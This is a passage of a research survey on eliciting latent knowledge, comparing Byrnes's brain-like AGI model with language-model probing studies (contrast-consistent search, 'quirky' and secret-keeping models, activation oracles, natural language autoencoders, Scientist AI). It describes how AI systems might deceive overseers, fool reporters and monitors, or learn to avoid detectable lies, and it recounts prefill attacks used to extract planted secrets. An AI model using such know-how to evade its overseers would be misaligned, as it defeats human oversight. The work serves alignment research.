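Byrnes's simplified model of this circuit can be written in two lines. Let p(t) be an assessor's output at time t, and R(t) the value that the hardwired circuitry supplies when it has evidence. The signal that the assessor learns from is

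s(t) = R(t) during an override, and s(t) = p(t) the rest of the time.

Learning adjusts the assessor so that p(t) predicts s(t + δ), where δ is a fraction of a second. Between overrides, the assessor learns to match its own output a moment later, so only overrides bring in outside information. It therefore learns to predict the next override, however far away that is. In textbook reinforcement learning, it would instead predict the discounted sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to predicting the next override, partly because people don't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for forty seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for twenty.

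If predictions could only spread backwards by a third of a second per attempt, learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take about ten million holidays. Byrnes proposes that the assessors avoid this problem by reading the world model's internal variables as well as the senses. The idea "I'm fetching my sweater" is active at the bottom of the stairs and still active when the warmth arrives, so an assessor can learn the connection from a single experience. In another example, the neurons that represent kittens shivering in the rain help a person recognise such a scene and reason about it. An assessor that predicts crying can learn to use the same neurons, and then just imagining the kittens may bring on tears.

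### Which parts of the neuroscience are in dispute

Byrnes presents this as his current view, not as the consensus among neuroscientists. He expects the strongest opposition to learning from scratch to come from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution has built specialised modules into the mind. He also lists as opponents Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thinking as a kind of probabilistic program, and researchers who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex can already do useful things before it learns. He criticises a 2019 paper by Tony Zador for discussing innate and learned behaviour without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in this respect. He counts Randall O'Reilly, who has explicitly endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch, as a supporter, and probably Jeff Hawkins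 and Dileep George too.

Newborn babies could provide a test, because any useful behaviour they haven't learned would have to come from the Steering Subsystem. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movement at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But studies of newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Older babies have had time to learn, since by three months a baby has been awake for about four million seconds.

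Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of Byrnes's theory, adds evidence from animals. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored many specific rules there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's centre for learning associations, an arrangement that looks like a set of separately trained assessors. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that human brains contain Thought Assessors, and the article calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes says he doesn't have very solid evidence for the detailed wiring he proposes.

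The problem of eliciting latent knowledge arises in a brain-like AGI if it has a large learned world model without labels, whether or not the human cortex starts from nothing. If Byrnes's opponents are right that evolution builds some concepts into the cortex, programmers might similarly be able to give the AGI a few concepts whose location they know. A reporter could start from those concepts, which would make eliciting knowledge easier than if the AGI learned everything from scratch.

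### Comparing the parts with ARC's

| SmartVault | Brain-like AGI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| World model | World model inside the Thought Generator | Also models the agent itself, and goes on learning during use |
| Latent state | The current thought | Contains plans and choices as well as beliefs |
| Planner | The rest of the Thought Generator, guided by valence | Keeps or drops thoughts one after another |
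| Learned model of human ratings | Valence assessor | Scores the thought and not a predicted video |
| Reporter | An assessor trained on human labels | Gives a score on one dimension instead of answering any question |

A Thought Assessor takes the AGI's thought itself as input, whereas the SmartVault's planner relies on predicted video. If the AGI is thinking about covering the lens, an assessor could in principle respond to that thought, even if the resulting video would look perfect. Whether it does depends on its training.

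Unlike ARC's reporter, which takes a question, a Thought Assessor takes only a thought and returns a number. It therefore acts like a reporter with one fixed question. To ask a different question, the programmers would have to train another assessor.

Many of the assessors that Byrnes describes also track what a thought is about, not whether it is true. An assessor for "diamond" should respond equally strongly whether the AGI thinks the diamond is safe or gone. It would show that the AGI was thinking about diamonds, but it wouldn't answer ARC's question. For that, the programmers would need an assessor for the whole claim "the diamond is in the room", and it would have to distinguish believing the claim from imagining it.

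### Three kinds of Thought Assessor

In a brain-like AGI, programmers could replace goosebumps and stress hormones with anything they liked. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which describes the 2026 revision, Byrnes pictures a slot in the source code where programmers can put any reward function they choose. He suggests three kinds of assessor to go with it.

Safety assessors would score whether a thought or plan involves the AGI being helpful, deceiving or manipulating anyone, or tampering with its own code or motivation. Others would score whether anyone gets hurt, whether the plan has a low impact by common-sense standards, and whether an ethical person might plausibly do the same thing. Byrnes thinks helpfulness alone might cover all of these, but he would like separate scores so that programmers could change how much each one counts.

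Task assessors would score progress on the job, such as whether a plan will lead to a better solar panel. Byrnes thinks an AGI with only these motives would be catastrophic. He also isn't sure they are necessary, because a helpful AGI would work on solar panels if its supervisor wanted it to.

Interpretability assessors would show programmers what the AGI was thinking about without influencing its choices. Byrnes imagines training 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary, so that one would respond to thoughts about aardvarks and another to thoughts about zooplankton. He expects machine-learning specialists to think of much better versions. He suggests that ten million assessors might add only 1% to the AGI's computation, but admits that this is a hope. He thinks the brain's valence assessor is much more accurate than its salivation assessor because it uses vastly more neurons,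 so assessors that use very little computation could also be very crude.

The AGI needs a single valence for each thought, so the programmers have to combine the safety and task scores. Byrnes warns against just adding them up. In an invented example, one plan scores 8 on each of three safety assessors, and another scores 0, 0 and 100. The totals are 24 and 100, so the second plan wins despite failing two of the three. If each score is capped at 10, the totals become 24 and 10, and the first plan wins. Byrnes suggests this sort of diminishing return, or a minimum score that a plan must reach on every safety assessor.

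The interpretability assessors are the closest match to ARC's reporter, because the AGI gets no reward for producing thoughts that they score in a particular way. But a safety assessor's scores affect which thoughts the AGI keeps. If it wrongly gives high scores to some harmful plans, the AGI's search will tend to find them, as the SmartVault's planner would find plans that fool its reporter. In a brain-like AGI, valence also trains the Thought Generator to produce thoughts that score well, so learning as well as search would lead the AGI to such plans.

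### Training on labelled videos

In the brain, the Steering Subsystem supplies the ground truth for each assessor. It can detect in hindsight whether someone got goosebumps, but no simple circuit can detect whether someone was honest. Byrnes's most obvious suggestion is to have the AGI watch a large number of YouTube videos while people label, moment by moment, which assessors should be active. For a "human flourishing" assessor, they would mark good examples of human flourishing and moments when someone says those words. Byrnes expects the assessor to connect most strongly to the AGI's own concept of human flourishing, if it has one, and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness and wisdom. The programmers would then stop labelling and freeze the assessors, or perhaps label again from time to time as the world model changed.

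This is ARC's starting proposal in a new setting, and it has the same weakness, which is clearest when people label the AGI's own behavior.

Suppose labellers let the AGI act and mark each of its statements as honest or dishonest. One assessor that fits their labels responds when the AGI says something it believes is false, and another responds when it says something people will find out is false. The two agree on every lie the labellers notice. But the labellers mark the lies they miss as honest, which favours the assessor that only responds to detectable lies. In Byrnes's terms, such labels don't distinguish an AGI that said something dishonest from one that got caught saying something dishonest.

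An assessor that predicts getting caught closely resembles ARC's human simulator, except that it predicts what people will believe about the AGI's conduct rather than about the diamond. If the assessor also contributes to valence, it would make the AGI dislike plans in which people discover its lies, and so push it towards lies that they can't discover. Byrnes thinks that an AGI motivated both to be honest and to avoid getting caught might be good enough, but he still considers the method risky.

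Videos of other people avoid part of this problem. A film can show Alice lying to Bob without Bob ever finding out, and the labellers will still mark her as deceptive, so the assessor gets examples of successful lies. But the labellers are viewers too, and they won't mark a lie that viewers would miss. An assessor that tracked what a viewer would notice would therefore still fit every label.

### The first-person problem

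Videos of Alice also raise what Byrnes calls the first-person problem, which ARC's example doesn't have. The videos may teach the AGI to recognise deception by Alice and assign that deception a negative valence, but the programmers want the AGI to be averse to deceiving people itself. Byrnes would be delighted to hear that an AGI disliked being deceptive, but if it disliked people being deceptive, he would want its owners to shut it off before it escaped human control. An AGI with that motive might try to stop people from lying to one another, and the motive wouldn't rule out deceiving them to do so.

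Byrnes wants early AGIs to have first-person preferences, so that they regard harm they caused as much worse than harm they had nothing to do with. This should make them cautious and inclined to do nothing when in doubt. People sometimes argue that it is better to care about how the world turns out than about one's own part in it, and Byrnes agrees that humans could do with less concern about credit and blame. But he doesn't think an AGI could easily avoid responsibility by delegating the harm, just as someone who builds a robot to rob a bank can't convince anyone, including themselves, that only the robot is to blame.

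Byrnes doesn't know how to turn labels on other people's behaviour into first-person preferences. He later wrote a series of essays about how people form a concept of themselves, partly to answer this question, but ended up with only a vague idea and little hope that it would work. The alternative is to label the AGI's own actions, but this brings back the problem of undetected lies, and the actions themselves might be dangerous.

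A commenter on Byrnes's series suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of itself. The AGI could then learn that "I am being honest" means that people watching it would say it was being honest. This connects the label to the AGI's own conduct, but it also defines honesty by what observers would conclude, so the human simulator would become the intended result.

The first-person problem matters less if the programmers only want information. "Is the diamond in the room?" has the same answer whoever moved the diamond. An interpretability assessor for deception might respond both when the AGI is planning a lie and when it is reading a spy novel. That would cause false alarms but wouldn't give the AGI a bad motive.

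### Two routes to proving what the world model means

Byrnes worries that even with thousands of assessors, programmers would get only a partial and distorted view of the world model. He is also wary of relying on people to inspect it directly. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* notes that some of what an AGI learns may be impossible to put into words, like the habits that make a salesperson charismatic. If understanding a single entry in the world model takes careful study, it is unclear how anyone could get through millions of them.

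Ideally, programmers could look at the state of the world model and the assessors and prove that the AGI was motivated to be honest. They would first have to prove what parts of the world model mean, which is ontology identification again. Byrnes thinks this is probably impossible, but he describes two ways someone might try.

One approach starts from the idea that the world consists of objects in three-dimensional space. Researchers would define those objects unambiguously, translate the AGI's understanding into the resulting language (or force the AGI to use that language), and prove theorems about what the AGI was trying to do. Byrnes doubts that this would get far, because many things people care about, such as honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell, and daytime, are hard to describe as objects in particular places.

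He tentatively attributed this approach to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds should all find useful. Wentworth replied that the description was basically accurate, except that his objects don't have to be in one place. In his account, an abstraction is natural largely because the same information about it is present in many parts of the world. For example, if a light meter outside your house gives a high reading, one outside your office probably will too, and "daytime" is the variable that captures what the readings have in common. Wentworth also thinks researchers may not need to define every human concept. If corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, turns out to be a natural abstraction, they might be able to do without many of the others.

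Byrnes remained mildly sceptical because an AGI will add concepts that people don't understand and imagine things that don't exist yet, such as technology for uploading minds. A definition would have to pick out the right thing in any future the AGI might bring about, not just in the present world. Wentworth expects the AGI's new concepts to be of the same kind as human ones. For example, someone from a desert tribe may have no concept of snow but could understand it if they came across it.

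For ARC's narrow questions, a language of objects in space may be more useful than Byrnes's examples suggest. The diamond and a picture of the diamond are different objects in different places, so such a language could express the distinction that the SmartVault's camera misses. Another participant in the discussion similarly argued that without this approach an AI might confuse happiness with pictures of happy people, but conceded that it might be impossible to write down a precise definition of honesty.

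Byrnes's other route starts from a world model that people can already read, such as Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge with hundreds of thousands of concepts that people have labelled. Researchers would try to match its contents to parts of the AGI's world model. Cyc isn't limited to objects in particular places, so it could include concepts such as honesty and daytime. Byrnes expects at best a fuzzy match, in which some concepts correspond to several on the other side and others correspond to none. But he is somewhat encouraged that software can learn to translate between languages without seeing translated examples, which suggests that if parts of two world models have the same internal structure, they probably describe the same thing. He knows of no work on this route, and says this may be because it is doomed or because no good readable world model is freely available for experiments.

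Matching by structure would have an advantage over ARC's reporter, because it doesn't depend on people judging answers. But a human simulator could still appear in another form. The AGI's world model will include a model of what people believe, and people's beliefs about diamonds have much the same structure as the facts about diamonds. The concept "the diamond is in the room" might therefore match the AGI's estimate of what its owner thinks as well as it matches the AGI's own view. These differ only where people are wrong, so the readable world model would need to represent mistaken beliefs and their causes in enough detail to distinguish the two.

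## What changed when the problem moved to language models

Nobody can test a reporter on a brain-like AGI, because none exists. Most experiments on ELK have instead used large language models, which researchers can download, retrain and inspect. A language model's latent state is its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word).

The SmartVault's planner is separate from its world model, whereas in an ordinary language model one network both represents the text and chooses the next token. A language model that works as an agent plans inside that network or in text that it writes. It usually doesn't search through thousands of candidate plans, so there is less pressure to find the rare one that fools a reporter. Its input is also text rather than a stream of sensor data, and nothing in that text corresponds to a covered camera lens.

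A language model may still need a reporter, even though its output is already in human language and anyone can ask it questions, because its answers depend on what training rewarded. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect.

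A language model can also represent what many different speakers believe. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help a model predict internet text. A reporter could therefore learn to report the beliefs of any of these speakers, not just those of the one human observer ARC worried about.

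Few studies keep a visual stream. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) examined a video classifier that labels both a strike and a gutter ball "bowling". The difference between its activations for the two clips more than tripled from layer 5 to the last layer, so the classifier seems to represent the outcome even though its label omits it. But the study compared only one pair of clips, and a simple classifier could already tell them apart at the first layer by superficial differences. Anyone watching could also see whether the pins fell.

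### Searching for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻).
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
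3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give each version a probability p of being true. The probe is linear, so it amounts to choosing one direction in the space of activations.

The loss for one question is

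L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

which CCS averages over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. With 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25.

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept whichever was more accurate on the test data. This requires labels, though they also describe a way to avoid using them in principle.

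They tested six models on ten datasets, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (after correcting for their bias towards particular answers) and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This had little effect on most of the models. In the worst-affected model, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

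The questioner could have checked all these answers, because the datasets came with labels. CCS was exciting because it didn't use the labels in training, so in principle someone could apply it to questions nobody can answer.

### What else is consistent under negation

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved that features other than knowledge can also minimize the CCS loss. For any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss. The first term is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute such a feature or that training would find it. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

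Their experiments showed that training does find other features. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the CCS probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, they described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random. The probes detected Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

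In another version of the experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. It explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. They did well on every other topic, so a few spot checks there would have missed the problem.

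These results have some limits. A model trained to follow instructions needed much more insistent prompts before the effect was as clear, and two simpler unsupervised methods handled the company texts well. Farquhar and colleagues also note that their probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, and might just detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer. Here too, the experimenters could check everything. They could show that a probe was following Alice only because they knew both her opinion and the right answer.

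*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to the subtraction step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions. The probe is then left to find the next most prominent difference, and CCS relies on that difference being knowledge.

Burns had suggested that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree that a better consistency test would fix the problem, because the beliefs of any reasonably coherent person also obey the rules of logic. This objection is especially serious for ELK. The owner of the SmartVault believes that the diamond is in the room and doesn't believe that it isn't, so a human simulator would pass the negation test as easily as a direct translator.

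### Quirky models

A fair test of a reporter needs a model that outputs falsehoods while representing the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) existing models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a specific kind of mistake when "Bob" did. For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, a model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, or gives a region's largest city as its capital. They fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on 12 datasets, which produced 96 quirky models.

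The most demanding test trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and then used them on Bob's hard ones. It copies two features of ELK, since people can label only what they understand and the output is wrong in exactly the cases that matter. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. They then worked out how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance the probe recovered:

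(probe's AUROC − untruthful AUROC) / (truthful AUROC − untruthful AUROC).

The best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the untruthful figure of 0.53 and the truthful figure of 0.87. When the questions were no harder than the training ones, the best probe recovered 89%. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer instead. Both kinds fit the training data, because Alice's answers are true and also match the model's output.

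The best probe used correct labels. CCS's advantage was supposed to be that it could use unlabelled data, but it recovered only 15% of the gap when trained on everything, including Bob's hard questions, compared with 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions. Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise activations unlike those for Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could flag a suspect answer but would not supply a better one.

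These are some of the most encouraging results for probes, but the questioner could again check the answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't test questions that defeat human experts because they couldn't have measured success. Their "hard" questions had, for example, larger numbers to add. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules that have little to do with what a person would believe. A probe that avoids Bob's rules could still reflect the beliefs of the people who labelled its training data.

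### Models that keep a secret

Bob gives wrong answers. Other researchers train models to withhold an answer that they use. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds:

- A Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear anywhere in its training data.
- A side-constraint model receives an instruction in Base64, a code that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. It follows the instruction but won't reveal it.
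- A user-gender model gives advice suited to a man or to a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess each secret. Prefill attacks helped it most. In these, the experimenters write the start of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Prefill-based methods uncovered more than 90% of the instructions and genders. The experimenters could also have the model write the user's next message, since its training in secrecy may apply only to the assistant's side of the conversation. Both methods depend on the model's output being language, and the second also depends on its ability to write as different speakers. Neither has an obvious counterpart for a predictor of camera footage.

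Methods that read the activations also helped the auditor, though less. They translated activations into likely next words or broke them down into features with descriptions. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models when the auditor asked for the word outright. Cywiński and colleagues think that a model can refuse such a request without representing the secret internally, so its activations may not reveal the word. Reading the Taboo models' activations had looked far more successful in an earlier draft, because those models were trained on little except their secrets, which left unusually clear traces. The traces faded when Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much ordinary conversation to the training data.

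The experimenters knew every secret because they had planted it, and they told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. The secrets were also ordinary human concepts, so an auditor that found the word "gold" didn't have to translate it from an alien ontology, the step ARC thought would be the central difficulty. More recently, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained test models from which it is considerably harder to extract withheld information (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

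### Training a model to read activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something with the same inputs and outputs as ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions in English about the original's activations. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the program adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

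h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives every inserted activation the same strength as the one already there.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the standing instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it was shown. All the answers came from the text, so training needed no information about what the model "really" knew.

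The oracles were then tested on finding the secrets of Cywiński and colleagues' models, although their training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. They named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For the Base64 instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles often guessed wrong, and they gave an answer even when they had little evidence.

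A correct answer from an oracle is hard to interpret, because the oracle might reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion, and it closely resembles ARC's human simulator. To discourage it, they cut passages of a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text alone. This and other changes raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, but its answers still often included made-up details.

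Agreement between repeated answers helps show which ones to trust. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, in which 94.3% of the answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle's stated numerical confidence gives no useful signal. The most accurate method was to score a list of possible answers, but the auditor has to be able to write that list. Agreement also can't expose a mistake that the oracle makes every time, and a human simulator would make such mistakes.

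It might seem that an oracle would read a secret-keeping model better after training on that model's own activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the reverse. They trained models on the Taboo game and compared three kinds of oracle. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. One trained on a model with a different secret managed 71%, and one trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. A simple probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to say it. Perhaps the oracle had learned to treat something present in every training example as background. (The 94% is much higher than Karvonen and colleagues' 21%, probably in part because these models had trained on nothing but the game.)

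Bersia and Gaintseva's result shows that a reader can have the information, answer other questions, and still leave out one fact. They could detect the omission only because they knew the word. The result matters for ARC's design, in which the reporter trains on the same world model it later reports on.

### Readers that need no answers

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed question-and-answer data from the main training. In their system, developed at the AI company Anthropic, one language model turns an activation h into a passage of English z, and another turns the passage back into an activation ĥ(z). Both train to reduce the average of

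‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

The passage must contain all the information the second model needs to reconstruct the activation. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used the system to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to English messages, and the explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. They could confirm that explanation by looking at the data.

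The explanations also suggested that Claude sometimes suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. This comes closer to a real case of ELK than any of the planted secrets, because nobody knew the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly check whether Claude was suspicious, but they showed that signs of suspicion appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the explanations track something related to suspicion, though it doesn't verify the explanation of any single activation.

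The explanations contain falsehoods. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might include the false claim that the text mentions a certain king. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective allows this because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a similar system built by Chalnev, whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

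The system's starting point raises a further doubt, because its explanations begin as accounts of what a reader would see. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the first model to summarize the text leading up to each activation. The main training can add information that the text lacks, but the loss doesn't require the finished explanation to separate what the model believes from what a reader would believe.

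### Describing a better judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) works on the model's answers instead of its activations. The method adds a description of the judge to every training prompt. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better judge than any used in training. If training tends to produce a model that gives answers its judge will accept, the hope is that the model will answer truthfully when the prompt describes a perfect judge.

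In the arithmetic experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model says whether it is correct. Each prompt includes a number, s, for how suggestible the judge is. When the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. Agreeing gets the higher reward whenever s is above 1. The training prompts used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test prompts described a judge with s = 0.

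| Training | Accepts the user's wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to adjust to the judge, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

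Anyone can check these sums, so the program could use the right answers to calculate the reward, which was 1 for a correct objection and 0 for a mistaken one. The developers couldn't calculate this reward for a question that nobody can answer. For values of s below 1, training also rewarded the truth directly, so the model had to extend a pattern it had already seen.

In their other experiment, they trained a model on political articles with four kinds of slant, each labelled, and then asked it for "UNBIASED" writing. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels, but the original model had scored 82.0% before this training. Another language model graded the writing, with no factual answer to check it against.

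For ELK, much depends on how the model represents a perfect judge. It may have learned to predict what people imagine such a judge would say. If so, it would repeat any mistakes that everyone shares.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe without a full solution to ELK. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to assign probabilities to claims. It would treat a sentence in its training data as something that somebody wrote, and leave open whether the sentence is true. This bears directly on the problem of many speakers, because "Alice says the review is positive" and "the review is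 positive" become different claims with different probabilities.

If D is the data and T a theory, the probability of a claim is

P(claim | D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(claim | T),

summed over all the theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory with 90% probability gives a plan a 1% chance of losing the diamond, and a rival theory with 10% probability gives it an 80% chance. The overall risk is then 8.9%. Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for another AI by blocking any plan whose risk exceeded a set limit. An earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, considers a more cautious rule that goes by the most alarming theory that is still plausible, which here would give 80%.

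A guardrail of this kind only has to avoid rating a harmful plan as low-risk. Honestly reporting uncertainty would be enough for that, so the guardrail doesn't have to extract everything the predictor represents.

The stated guarantee is that, as computation grows without limit, training should converge on the probabilities that follow from the data and the system's initial assumptions. More computation should therefore make the predictor both more accurate and safer. For the cautious rule, there are also proofs that the estimated risk is an upper bound on the true risk under certain conditions, including that the true theory is among those the system considers.

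The main objection is that a real network will only approximate those probabilities, and the guarantee doesn't limit how large its errors can be on a particular plan. As with ARC's reporter, a planner's search would tend to find plans where the errors are largest.

ELK adds a difficulty about meaning, because the claim "the diamond is in the room" has to connect to something in the theories. Every case that people have been able to check fits "people would conclude that the diamond is in the room" equally well. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem involves the same kind of tie. An ideal predictor would consider both readings and report a substantial risk when they diverged, provided its initial assumptions gave both a reasonable probability. A trained network might settle on one reading. If it settled on what people would conclude, it would confidently approve the plan that puts a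 picture in front of the lens.

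## Whether brain-like AGI is the more natural fit

Experiments on language models leave out much of what made ARC's example difficult, such as the camera and the separate planner. A brain-like AGI would bring back something like both, so it may look like the more natural system to build a reporter for. The case for that view has four premises:

- A brain-like AGI has a model that predicts what it will observe.
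- It chooses plans by their predicted results, so its search tends to find plans that mislead.
- It doesn't learn its world model from human sentences.
- It speaks because of what it expects speaking to achieve, so asking it questions can't replace a reporter.

Nobody has built such a system, so all four depend on Byrnes's account of how one would work.

### Is there a separate prediction to question?

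ARC's predictor is easy to query. Anyone can give it a sequence of commands, including ones the planner would never have considered, and ask a reporter about the result.

Byrnes instead describes the Thought Generator as combining the world model with the "actor", the part of a reinforcement learner that picks actions. A thought such as "I'm going to the shop" contains a decision to go, an expectation of getting there and a rough plan for the journey. Reinforcement learning guides which thoughts come to mind, within the limits set by the senses and the world model.

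Byrnes thinks that people and other vertebrates compare many of their options by considering them one at a time. For example, someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keeps the better idea. They can't have both thoughts at once, because each is a pattern spread over nearly the whole cortex, and the two patterns require the same neurons to do different things. He cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, whose brain activity represented one route and then the other.

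This could leave a reporter with less to read. The SmartVault's latent state has to include everything that affects the predicted video, while a brain-like AGI's thought may include only what the AGI is attending to. For example, the AGI might think "I'll slide this picture in front of the lens" and know that the burglar will then leave with the diamond, without necessarily representing the diamond in that thought. The knowledge would be in the connections of its world model, so a reporter that reads only current activity would miss it.

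People could ask about the diamond to make the AGI think about it, but what it thinks next depends partly on what it wants. The Thought Generator quickly drops thoughts with very negative valence. An AGI that disliked deceiving people might therefore stop thinking about the deceptive side of a plan but keep the plan. The alignment researcher Alex Turner gives a similar human example, in which someone who wants a golden laptop dwells on how buying it will stimulate the economy and so help people. Because they want luxury, they describe the purchase to themselves in a way that appeals to their altruism. A reporter that read this thought accurately would describe the purchase as an act of charity.

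Desire can distort the world model only so far. In Byrnes's account, the model's expectations come from predictive learning, which corrects the model when it mispredicts a sensory input. People can avoid thinking about their bank balance without coming to believe they are rich. The hidden fact is therefore probably still in the model, but the reporter may have no way to retrieve it.

A language model is closer to ARC's predictor in this respect, because researchers can run it on any text and record the activations. But it may also mix plans with predictions. Byrnes once listed thoughts that mix the two among the ingredients of brain-like AGI that popular machine-learning algorithms mostly or totally lacked. A commenter suggested that a language model that plans in writing might have them. Byrnes deleted the passage, saying that something like it was true but would take some work to pin down.

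### Does the agent look for plans that mislead?

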